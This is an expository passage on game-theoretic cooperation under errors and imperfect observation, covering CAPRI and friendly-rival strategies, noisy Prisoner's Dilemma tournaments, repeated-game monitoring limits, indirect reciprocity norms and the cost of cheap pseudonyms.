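Murase and Baek picked a memory-three solution that they could describe in plain language and named it CAPRI after its rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and in all other cases defect.

1. Cooperate if both players cooperated in the last three rounds.
2. After defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation, accept the partner's punishment and keep cooperating.
3. If the partner defects from mutual cooperation, punish it by defecting once, then cooperate again.
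4. If either player cooperates during mutual defection, take the chance to recover cooperation.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose both players use CAPRI and Bob makes a mistake:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | Bob's error |
| 2 | D | C | Alice punishes and Bob accepts |
| 3 | C | C | The punishment is over |
| 4 | C | C | Both continue to cooperate |

Each player gets 5 once and 0 once, so neither has gained. No defensible strategy can recover faster, because Alice has to defect at least once to make up for her loss. After round 5, the mistake is no longer in either player's memory.

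These rules would not be safe with a memory of only two rounds. Bob could then repeat the following cycle:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |

Alice averages 2 and Bob 3.25. She punishes Bob's round 4 defection when the cycle restarts, but never his round 2 defection. In round 3, she remembers only that she defected and that Bob then defected while she cooperated. She would remember the same thing if she had made a mistake and Bob had punished it, so she accepts his defection as punishment. With a third round of memory, she would see that Bob had defected first, and CAPRI would defect under rule 5.

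### What the guarantees leave out

Both of CAPRI's guarantees concern long-run averages without discounting, and the efficiency guarantee also assumes that errors are vanishingly rare. CAPRI repairs any single error, but a second error in the next three rounds sends two CAPRI players into mutual defection until one of them cooperates by mistake. At a 1% error rate, they spend about 6% of their time stuck this way, which lowers their average payoff to about 2.86. Two generous tit-for-tat players average 2.97 at the same error rate, so an agent that mostly meets copies of itself may reasonably prefer that strategy.

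CAPRI is also harsh on a partner that always cooperates. If CAPRI defects by mistake, the partner keeps cooperating. The resulting history fits none of the first four rules, so CAPRI keeps defecting until two well-timed errors occur. When errors are rare, CAPRI earns nearly 5 per round and its partner almost nothing. The strategy of Yi and colleagues defects against such a partner about a third of the time, averaging 3.67 per round to its partner's 2.

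The designers wanted this behaviour, which the first two criteria do not require, so they added a third, distinguishability. It requires a strategy to earn more than an unconditional cooperator does when the two meet. Otherwise unconditional cooperators could spread through a population by chance, and defectors could then exploit them. Four of the eight memory-two solutions and about 4.3 trillion of the memory-three ones meet this criterion. But these strategies protect a cooperative population by exploiting unconditional cooperators, who are clearly willing partners and with whom a cooperative agent should get along.

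In evolutionary simulations, players tend to copy those who earn more, and new strategies occasionally appear. Murase and Baek prove that no new strategy is more likely than chance to take over a population of friendly rivals. When they added CAPRI to a set of strategies that react only to the partner's last move, CAPRI became the most common strategy under almost all conditions.

However, Murase and Baek had added CAPRI to the population themselves. In 2023, they let new strategies arise from among all memory-three strategies and found that friendly rivals played only a minor role in ordinary mixed populations, where being just a partner or just a rival was often enough. Friendly rivals became dominant when players interacted within small groups and sometimes imitated members of other groups. A strategy then had to avoid losing to its neighbours while also helping its group to prosper.

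Mistakes are harder to handle when more than two people play the same game. In a public goods game with three players, Alice may see Bob defect and not know whether he is attacking her or punishing Charlie's mistake. A friendly rival for *n* players therefore needs a memory of at least *n* rounds. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, construct one that uses the last 2*n* − 1 rounds, or five rounds for three players. It compares how often each player has defected since everyone last cooperated. Those who have defected most cooperate while the others punish them, until their defection counts are equal. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, groups of two, three and four achieved full cooperation in 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of rounds. Murase and Baek warn that, at any fixed error rate, the method may fail once a group is large enough.

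### Tournaments with noise

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat, which won without these reversals, finished below tenth place. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%.

An entry by Otto Borufsen, second in the error-free reruns, came tenth. It resembles tit-for-tat but has routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds, it checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and if so starts defecting. In a larger field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since the original entrants did not know they would have to cope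 with errors.

Forgiving strategies can do well against a mix of opponents. Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that generous and contrite tit-for-tat both scored well against Axelrod's entrants with 1% noise, while win-stay lose-shift scored poorly, according to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023).

Hutter's own design starts with a statistical form of forgiveness. It plays tit-for-tat until it has cooperated five times. After that, it cooperates as long as the number of times its partner has answered cooperation with defection is less than about two standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. With 5% noise, 400 rounds of cooperation would produce about 20 such defections, and the design tolerates about 28. A partner can therefore get away with around eight extra defections, or 2% of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the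 allowance is about 43 extra defections, or 0.4%. The share of rounds a partner can exploit shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas generous tit-for-tat keeps forgiving at the same rate.

Meanwhile, the program estimates how often its partner cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. If these estimates show that another strategy would earn significantly more than the program has earned so far, it switches to the best response. This combination outscored all previous strategies against a library of 239 opponents at every noise level tested, from 0% to 10%. But it did badly against a copy of itself. Each copy's estimates showed that the other was forgiving, so both began to defect and cooperation collapsed.

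Hutter therefore made the program return to the forgiving mode if adapting has earned it less than cooperating did, or if its partner is averaging more than 3. The first condition restores cooperation between copies, and the second removes the reward for extortion. The revised version scored slightly lower in the tournament but still beat the best earlier strategies at every noise level.

The second rule has an unavoidable drawback, which again comes from the conflict over bullying. The best response to a memory-one extortioner gives the extortioner a payoff of more than 3, so no agent can both respond optimally to every memory-one partner and ensure that its partners gain nothing from extortion.

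A partner can also slightly outscore the revised program. The best reply to it is tit-for-tat, which retaliates for the program's errors while the program forgives tit-for-tat's. At 5% noise, that partner averages about 3.05 and the program about 2.8. Hutter accepts this because the aim was to score well, not to outscore the partner.

The "Bayesian Reciprocator" in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) also makes inferences about its partner. It outcompeted existing rule-based strategies in evolutionary contests and sustained cooperation across a wider range of noise levels.

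### When the players see different things

Observation errors, unlike execution errors, can leave the two players with different records of the game. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) uses a standard model in which each player privately receives a good or bad signal about the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. Tit-for-tat then loses its guarantee of equal payoffs. If it misreads a permanent defector's move with probability *μ*, it mistakenly cooperates with the same probability and averages 1 − *μ*, while the defector averages 1 + 4*μ*. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) conjectures that the imitation strategies it studies may stop being unbeatable for the same reason.

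Misperception does the most damage to strategies that depend on knowing who was at fault. Suppose two contrite players are cooperating and Bob misreads Alice's cooperation as defection. He defects to punish her, believing he is justified. Alice knows she cooperated, so she sees his defection as unprovoked and punishes him in turn. Neither has any reason to feel contrite, so they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

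Misreadings disrupt cumulative reciprocity more slowly. During mutual cooperation, each misreading adds a defection that never happened to the partner's total. Once the two players' misreadings total more than 2Δ, at least one player's count exceeds its tolerance, and that player starts to defect. Li and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem by showing both players how often each had actually cooperated.

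One misreading is enough to lead two CAPRI players into mutual defection. Alice punishes a defection that never happened, Bob punishes her for it, and within a few rounds neither sees a history after which CAPRI cooperates. After three rounds of mutual defection their records agree again, but they keep defecting until an execution error gets them out. Yi and colleagues, and Murase and Baek, both conclude that their strategies can cope with misreadings only if misreadings are rare enough. For CAPRI, misreadings have to be much rarer than execution errors. If the two are equally common, a pair spends about half its time in mutual defection.

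Simpler rules handle observation errors better. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation three rounds after a misreading. Generous tit-for-tat works even if the players disagree about who is to blame, and with 1% observation errors it still earns an average payoff of 2.98 when playing a copy of itself. But it is one of the strategies that a permanent defector can exploit throughout the game.

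## How the quality of observation limits cooperation

Generous tit-for-tat and CAPRI both do worse when moves go wrong. A better strategy might recover part of the loss, but some of it comes from players' imperfect information about each other's moves, and no strategies can prevent that part if each player maximizes their own payoff. Economists call this problem imperfect monitoring. Monitoring is public if both players see the same signal of what happened, even a misleading one, and private if each sees a separate signal.

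### One signal for two players

Suppose the two traders open a shop together. Each week, each partner works (cooperates) or shirks (defects). Neither can see what the other did, only whether the week's takings were good or bad. The payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 are now averages over good and bad weeks, so partners learn nothing more from their own earnings. If both work, 10% of weeks are bad, rising to 50% if one shirks.

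Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analysed games of this kind. To deter shirking, a bad week has to cost each partner something later, for instance because both then start to shirk. Let *K* be that cost, measured in weekly payoffs, and let *b* be the probability of a bad week when both work. One partner's shirking multiplies this probability by *l*, here 5. A partner who works expects to lose *bK* to punishment, and one who shirks expects to lose *lbK*. Shirking brings an immediate gain of *g* = T − R = 2, so it does not pay if

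(*l* − 1)*bK* ≥ *g*, or *bK* ≥ *g*/(*l* − 1)

Honest partners lose *bK* every week on average, so the most that each can earn is

R − *g*/(*l* − 1) = 3 − 2/4 = 2.5

In this equilibrium nobody shirks, so every punishment falls on two innocent people, and both know it. But if they were going to overlook bad weeks, each would do better by shirking.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, derives the same limit from a strategy called tolerant grim trigger. After a bad week, the partners use a shared random draw to decide whether to carry on working or to shirk forever. More patient partners can punish a smaller share of bad weeks, but a breakdown costs them more when it comes, and the two effects cancel exactly:

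| δ | Share of bad weeks punished | Average weeks of work before a breakdown | Payoff | Payoff if they punished every bad week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 27 | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | 297 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.33% | 2,997 | 2.5 | 1.02 |

With these probabilities, the formula holds only if δ is at least 0.77, because below that even certain punishment would not deter shirking. With these payoffs, *l* must also be greater than 2, or the punishments would use up everything the partners gain from working. The limit applies only to equilibria in which both partners always act alike. Partners who took turns shirking would also average 2.5, so an asymmetric arrangement may do better when *l* is below 5.

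Since only the ratio *l* matters, false alarms do more lasting harm than missed defections. If bad weeks never happened while both partners worked, *l* would be infinite and the loss would disappear, even if shirking caused a bad week only 5% of the time. The partners would need to be more patient, with a δ of about 0.95 or higher.

Tolerance also makes an agent easier to exploit. Against tolerant grim trigger, a partner who always shirks averages 2.5, the same as it would have earned by working, while the agent averages 0.625, below its security value of 1. Neither average depends on how patient the players are. At δ = 0.99, an agent that punished every bad week would get 0.98 against this partner, but only 1.18 with a copy of itself.

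### Getting round the limit

Partners who act differently from each other cannot always avoid the losses caused by imperfect observation. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, studied two partners who choose how much effort to put into a project and see only whether it succeeds. In one numerical example, each would earn 0.36 at the efficient level of effort and 0.27 if they played only once. In the repeated game, no equilibrium gives them an average of more than 0.30, however patient they are. To reach 0.30, both work so hard that success is certain, which takes more effort than the project is worth. A failure then proves that somebody shirked, so there are no false alarms, but the extra effort reduces what the partners gain.

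Radner and colleagues note that a fully efficient equilibrium exists again if the partners do not discount the future. Only the long-run average payoff matters then, so a partner has no reason to pursue gains whose effect on that average shrinks to nothing over time.

An agent can make use of this even when the future is discounted slightly. After a trial period, it could apply a test like Hutter's and stop working only if the number of bad weeks is four standard deviations above what two honest partners would produce. Over 10,000 weeks, honest partners expect 1,000 bad ones, and the agent tolerates 1,120. Each week of shirking adds 0.4 to the expected number, so a partner can shirk in about 300 weeks, or 3%, without failing the test. Averaged over all weeks, the partner gains 0.06 per week and the agent loses 0.09. A permanent shirker would fail the test soon after the trial period, and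 two copies of the agent would each get almost 3. They would not be in equilibrium, because each could gain a little by shirking as often as the other's test allows. The limit of 2.5 therefore comes from requiring that no one ever gain by defecting, and an agent that accepts a small loss can exceed it.

Another remedy is to delay the evidence. Suppose the partners see both weeks' takings together at the end of every second week, and punish only if both weeks were bad. The same threat now deters shirking in either week, so the average loss halves and each partner earns about 2.75. Two bad weeks in a row are rare, so the punishment must be larger and the partners must be more patient. They also must not see the first week's result early, because if it was good, no punishment could follow and both would shirk in the second week. More generally, Chan and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Evident Events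 and the Value of Linking*, prove that when a group cannot draw on outside money, its long-run loss is at least the part of the short-run loss that becomes self-evident, meaning known to everyone, at the end of each period.

### Signals that show who defected

Now suppose the shop records each partner's takings separately. A partner who works has bad takings in 10% of weeks, and one who shirks has them in 50%. Whoever has a bad week pays 5 to the other partner. Shirking raises the chance of having to pay by 40 percentage points, which costs the shirker 2 on average and cancels the gain.

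Honest partners still pay an average of 0.5 per week for bad luck, the same amount they lost before. But now they also receive 0.5, so each earns the full 3. If a partner refuses to pay, both shirk from then on, so paying is worthwhile when δ is at least 5/7. This is Wolitzky's example with different numbers. Payments would not work with a single shared signal. If Alice had to pay Bob after every bad week, she would have a reason to work, but he would have an even stronger reason to shirk.

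Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals. Their central identifiability condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. In the shop with shared takings, a bad week is equally likely whether Alice or Bob shirks, so the condition fails. Wolitzky gives a version that requires at least three possible signals when two players have two actions each.

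The theorem holds without money, because players can compensate each other with future favours. A partner who owes a favour can work for a week while the other shirks. That week gives the pair 5 in total instead of 6, so each week of repayment loses 1. But bad luck strikes both partners, and most of their debts cancel. The balance between them grows only with the square root of the number of weeks, so the loss per week falls as the partnership gets longer. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, report that in games with finitely many actions the shortfall from full efficiency shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so halving it takes a game about four times as long. The paper also shows that delaying the evidence helps patient players very little once signals identify the deviator.

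Execution errors meet the identifiability condition because both players see who defected. This explains why contrite tit-for-tat, which makes the player at fault make amends to the victim, lost so little to these errors.

Even observing only one player well can be enough. Radner and colleagues point out that the loss in their example arises because both partners' efforts are hidden. If everyone can see what Alice does, a bad week is evidence against Bob alone, and he can compensate her without tempting her to shirk. An agent can therefore reduce the loss by making its own moves visible, even if it cannot observe its partner any better.

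### How precise the signals must be

The folk theorem takes the signals as given and lets patience grow without limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, ask how much of each is necessary. They prove that in any equilibrium, and for any way of deviating from it,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs]

The gain is the average immediate gain per round. To measure detectability, take each possible signal and find how much the deviation changes its probability, as a fraction of its original probability. Square these fractions and average them, weighting each by the signal's original probability. In the shop with shared takings, shirking raises the probability of a bad week from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers that of a good week from 0.9 to 0.5, so its detectability is

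0.1 × (0.4/0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.4/0.9)² ≈ 1.78

The variance term shows why some punishment of the innocent is unavoidable. If two players cooperated in every round, their payoffs would never vary, and the right-hand side would be zero. Defecting gains 2, so constant cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Punishment deters defection only if future payoffs depend on the signals, and noisy signals are sometimes bad even when everyone has cooperated. The exception is perfect observation, because it makes detectability unlimited.

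Very poor signals can nearly eliminate cooperation. Suppose each player's move produces its own signal, which is correct 51% of the time. The detectability of a defection is then only 0.0016. A player gains at least 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, and payoffs between 0 and 5 have a variance of at most 6.25. At δ = 0.9, the bound therefore implies that neither player cooperates in more than about 9% of rounds in any equilibrium. At δ = 0.99, the bound rules out almost no level of cooperation.

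Cooperation depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that players do little better than in a single game if this ratio is low enough, and that they can cooperate if it is high enough, provided that everyone sees the signals, each player's move has its own signal, and no signal is too rare. These two thresholds can be far apart. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with very short rounds, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, a payoff of 0.9 each requires a ratio of at least 2, but the proof that players can achieve it needs a ratio of about 339.

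If patience and precision both decline, the effects multiply. Suppose the signals' accuracy falls from 52% to 51%, which halves their advantage over a coin toss. Detectability depends on the square of that advantage, so it falls to a quarter. If the expected length of the game also halves, detectability multiplied by expected length falls to an eighth.

Playing more often does not necessarily help, because shorter rounds make the next round count for more but also bring less evidence. When evidence builds up steadily, halving the length of a round halves both detectability and 1 − δ, so their ratio stays about the same. When partners share one signal, it also matters whether the signal reports accidents or successes. According to Wolitzky, partners who always act alike can still cooperate in very short rounds if shirking causes more frequent accidents, though they lose the familiar *g*/(*l*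 − 1). If instead work causes occasional successes, they cannot cooperate at all, however patient they are. Most short rounds pass without a success even when both work, so a round without one is hardly evidence of shirking. They cannot reward a success either, because their payoff is already as high as it can be.

### When each player sees something different

Private signals make punishment harder to coordinate. After a bad public signal, each player expects the other to start defecting, so neither wants to go on cooperating alone. Suppose instead that Alice is confident Bob is cooperating and privately sees a bad signal. She concludes it is a false alarm, and Bob does not know she saw it. Punishing him would risk starting a feud, so she prefers to ignore the signal. But if she ignores every bad signal, Bob can defect without being punished.

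Cooperation is still possible in theory. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2006) prove a folk theorem for private signals that are almost public. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a more general folk theorem from 2022, in which players randomise their moves to limit what the others can infer from their own signals.

But these equilibria may be fragile. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers only strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players' private signals are independent given their moves, the only such equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. An agent has little reason to rely on strategies that work only at particular discount factors if it does not know exactly how patient its partner is.

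### Losses that remain with perfect signals

Perfect signals would eliminate false alarms and the punishments that follow them. But an agent that opens with cooperation would still lose the first round to a permanent defector.

Better signals do not settle disputes over terms either, because the 1994 folk theorem, like the earlier one, applies to unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. And if the traders change partners every week, observing their own past exchanges perfectly won't help them judge a new partner unless someone keeps records.

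## Reputation among changing partners

Suppose the traders now swap parcels with a different stranger every week. Tit-for-tat cooperates with each new partner, so a trader who always sends empty boxes collects 5 every week by moving from one victim to the next. An agent that knows nothing about strangers faces the same trade-off each week as in a single encounter. If it can find out how a stranger treated other people, it can respond as if they had met before.

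### Punishment without records

Communities can sometimes cooperate without records. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gives an example in which each player knows only their own experience. Everyone cooperates until they see a defection, and then defects against everybody. A cheat turns one partner into a defector, who then turns others. In a community of 1,000, about half the members are defecting within ten weeks. If the cheat is patient enough, the later losses outweigh the gain of 2 from cheating.

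Someone who sees the first defection might not want to pass the punishment on, because almost everybody else is still cooperating and they can slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, a public random draw after each round sometimes triggers an amnesty, and everyone goes back to cooperating. Amnesties are just frequent enough that a player in a fully cooperative community is indifferent between cooperating and starting a wave of defection. One more defector matters less when there are already several, so a player who has seen a defection prefers to join in. Amnesties also let the community recover from occasional errors.

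In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) describes a theorem that Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020. Suppose players can't recognise one another, and each has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. In a large enough community, every equilibrium then gives players little more than they would get from mutual defection, however patient they are.

To see why, suppose there are a million players, each with a 1% chance of being a permanent defector. If an ordinary player starts defecting in every round, the others see what they would have seen with one more permanent defector. 10,001 permanent defectors are about as likely as 10,000, so on average the change hardly affects how the others behave. But the player gains at least 1 point in each round where they would otherwise have cooperated. An equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much as constant defection,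 so it must almost never cooperate.

A player using Kandori's strategy is nearly secure, since it cooperates with a defector only once. But a single permanent defector anywhere in the community eventually stops the player from cooperating with anyone, even willing partners.

Recognising people helps if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play grim trigger separately. In a large community, the same pairs meet too rarely for this to work. Each player learns one person's move per round, so observing everyone takes about as many rounds as there are people. Wolitzky reports that gossip can solve the problem if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, because they then pass on more information as the community grows.

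### Scoring what people did

The simplest record shows only whether someone cooperated. Nowak and Sigmund proposed a rule of this kind, called image scoring, in 1998. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes their model, in which a donor can give up a payoff *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Helping improves the donor's score, refusing worsens it, and donors help recipients with good scores.

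Suppose donors know a recipient's score with probability *q*, and help when they don't know it. Someone who follows the rule among others who do so gives and receives equally often, and earns *b* − *c* for each pair of encounters. An established defector pays nothing but gets help only from donors who don't know its score, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Following the rule pays better if

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*

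If help costs 1 and is worth 3, donors must know the score more than a third of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same comparison gives

*q* > (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2

This is essentially the condition for grim trigger, with *q* in place of δ, and the payoffs match too. At *q* = 0.9, an agent that cooperates unless it knows of a bad score earns 3 with copies that have good scores and 0.9 against established defectors, who earn 1.4. The chance that the next partner knows about a defection deters cheating as much as an equal chance of meeting the same partner again.

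However, this calculation leaves out what happens to people who punish. Suppose Alice refuses to help Dave, a known defector. Her score gets worse, because the record shows only that she refused somebody. Bob then refuses Alice, and his score gets worse too. Alice could protect her score by helping Dave, but then nobody punishes him.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) state the objection more generally in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. Dave's score has no effect on Alice's future payoff, and helping him reduces her own payoff by the same amount as helping anyone else. She is therefore willing to help some people and refuse others only if she is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing.

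### Recording why someone defected

Observers can avoid penalising Alice if they also consider whom she refused. Contrite tit-for-tat does this between two players by treating some defections as justified. In a community, a social norm tells observers how to rate each action. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, compare four well-known norms:

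| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Alice keeps her good reputation when she refuses Dave. Under stern judging she would lose it by helping him, so she has a reason to punish him.

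Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable despite errors. They let the rating also depend on the donor's previous reputation, which gives eight situations to rate and 2⁸ = 256 ways of rating them. Donors can also use both reputations to decide whether to help, which gives 16 possible action rules and 4,096 combinations in all. Eight of these combinations, now known as the "leading eight", stood out. All of them rate helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad, and let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without penalty. They differ in how they rate a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and in how bad donors should treat bad recipients. The eight include simple standing and stern judging.

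Observers need far more information to apply these norms than to apply image scoring. To judge whether Alice was right to refuse Dave, they need to know Dave's reputation, which depends on the reputations of the people he refused, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have this much information.

Even if a norm can keep cooperation stable, agents must first learn to cooperate under it. Smit and Santos tested this with artificial agents that started with no strategy and learned from their payoffs. The agents belonged to two groups, and the norm could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. The agents could learn to cooperate fairly, but under fewer norms than the equilibrium analysis suggested. When the benefits of cooperation were low, they did so only if some of them were cooperative to begin with. If the majority group defected, the minority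 could not sustain cooperation even among its own members. Smit and Santos assumed that everyone sees the same reputations, as they might if a central judge announced them.

### When observers disagree

Without a central judge, people form their own opinions and sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose everyone follows stern judging, and Carol mistakenly thinks Alice is bad. Bob, who thinks Alice is good, helps her. Carol sees him help someone she considers bad, so she concludes that Bob is bad. When she refuses to help him, anyone who still thinks Bob is good concludes that Carol is bad.

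Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. Suppose that each observer sees different encounters, so that opinions are independent, and that a share *p* of all opinions are good. Two people then agree about a third with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If observers misjudge a fraction *e* of actions, *p* settles where

*p* = (1 − *e*)[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] + 2*ep*(1 − *p*)

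For any error rate above zero, the only solution is *p* = 1/2, so everyone ends up thinking badly of half the community. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who follow the norm then cooperate half the time and average 2.25, the same as if they tossed coins. Reputation no longer carries any information, because a permanent defector also wins approval half the time, whenever the observer thinks badly of its partner. The defector averages 3, while those who meet it average 0.5.

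Other norms work better, but not perfectly. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight norms fail to evolve when opinions are private and sometimes mistaken, and that those that do evolve cannot sustain full cooperation.

Forgiveness repairs errors between two tit-for-tat players, but it helps little when partners change and players rely on reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examined players who sometimes rate a bad action as good or help someone they consider bad. Generous ratings create new disagreements about who is good, and generous help goes partly to defectors. When the leading eight strategies competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors, generosity mostly reduced cooperation.

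Finer ratings work better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each observed action moves a person's score up or down by one point on a scale such as −5 to +5, and people count as good if their score is high enough. A single misjudgment rarely changes an observer's overall opinion of someone. Three of the leading eight kept cooperation at around 85% even when observers got 10% of actions wrong. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, from 2025, also favours reputations that change gradually.

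### What records can support in equilibrium

These simulations compare a few strategies. Economists have studied the case where players can use any strategy, and found that which records can support cooperation depends on when defection is most tempting.

Suppose strangers see each other's past moves but not whom they faced. Let *V* be how much more a player expects to earn in future after cooperating than after defecting. A player will cooperate with a cooperator only if *V* is at least T − R = 2, and will defect against a defector only if *V* is at most P − S = 1. Since the record doesn't show whom the player faced, *V* is the same in both cases and can't meet both conditions. Any *V* large enough to make players cooperate with cooperators also makes them cooperate with defectors.

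A strict equilibrium is one in which any deviation makes a player worse off. Wolitzky reports that constant defection is the only strict equilibrium whenever a player gains more by defecting against cooperators than against defectors, as is the case here. Heller and Mohlin reached the same result in 2018 with a different model.

Equilibria that are not strict can do better. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, constructs one in which players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A simple version works in the donation game with *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and δ = 0.9. Players help everyone who helped last time and 63% of those who refused. Helping costs 1 now and raises the chance of receiving help next time by 37 percentage points, which is also worth 1, so players gain nothing by either following the rule or breaking it. A permanent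 defector still gets help 63% of the time. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, also points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything.

In other games, defection gains more against defectors. Hunting a dangerous animal together may be like this, because the person who joins in alone takes the greatest risk. Clark and colleagues measure both temptations as fractions of the gain from mutual cooperation:

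*g* = (T − R)/(R − P) and *l* = (P − S)/(R − P)

Clark and colleagues study records that count a player's defections, including some recorded by mistake. A record is good while the count is below a fixed limit, and two players cooperate if both their records are good. This can be a strict equilibrium if *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*). The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give *g* = 1 and *l* = 1/2, so they don't meet this condition. One of the paper's examples, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, does meet it. It corresponds to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −4.

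Even then, cooperation is limited. A player whose next recorded defection will make their record bad could protect it by cooperating with everyone, including people with bad records. If a share *μ* of the population has good records, this earns 3*μ* − 4(1 − *μ*) per round, compared with 1 for someone with a bad record. People are willing to punish only if protecting the record earns no more than losing it, which requires *μ* to be at most 5/7. So even with long lives and very few errors, at least two sevenths of the population must have bad records, although everyone started out willing to cooperate. Both partners have good records in at most 51% of encounters, and the average payoff is no more than about 2.02.

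Wolitzky describes a record that removes this limit by also taking into account what the partner did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's record stays good as long as both players made the same move in every past encounter. Two players with good records cooperate, and all other pairs defect. After a player cheats, all later partners defect against them, so cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2, the same condition as with grim trigger. A player who cooperates while their partner defects also loses their good record, which gives players a strict incentive to punish. No one has to trace a chain of earlier reputations, and Clark and colleagues later showed that the equilibrium survives small amounts of noise.

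An alternative is to let players punish by refusing to trade instead of defecting. Wolitzky reports that a record of each player's own actions is then enough to sustain cooperation, provided that refusing gives a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player who expects a partner to cooperate doesn't want to refuse, so observers don't need to work out whether a refusal was justified.

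More detailed records can also do harm. Wolitzky cites a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last several repayments. A lender has no reason to turn away someone whose only default is about to drop off the record, so the oldest entry deters nobody. The same then applies to the next oldest entry, and so on, until lending collapses. Lending recovers if lenders see only whether the borrower has defaulted at all in that period.

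People may not use records as the theory assumes. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) ran an experiment with real payments and found that information about a partner's past play may not improve cooperation by itself (*Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*). Their estimates suggest that some participants defected whatever record they saw.

### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters only people who can't escape it. On many online platforms, a cheat can register again and look like any other newcomer. If members cooperate with newcomers, a cheat can collect 5 every week under a new name. To prevent this, the community has to treat newcomers worse than established members, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

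Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the cost. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. A share *α* of players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Newcomers pay dues: when one meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with a certain probability. That probability is just high enough that cheating and starting again doesn't pay. In a large community where errors are rare, the average payoff is

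1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

This is about 0.95 if players stay for ten rounds on average, and about 0.89 if they stay for five. Each player loses, in total, roughly half the payoff from one round of mutual cooperation, so the loss matters most where players come and go quickly.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one that charges every newcomer dues. A community could charge dues only after a round in which somebody misbehaved, but in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Established players must therefore earn more than newcomers, and the least wasteful way to arrange this is to transfer payoffs from newcomers to established players.

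Without records, partners who are free to leave lose more while building trust. Suppose each player has a 90% chance of surviving to the next round and can find a new partner at any time. A result that Wolitzky sets out implies that new partners must defect against each other for two rounds before they start cooperating. A player then averages 2.62 over a lifetime instead of 3. If new partners defected for only one round, a player would do slightly better by cheating and moving on than by staying.

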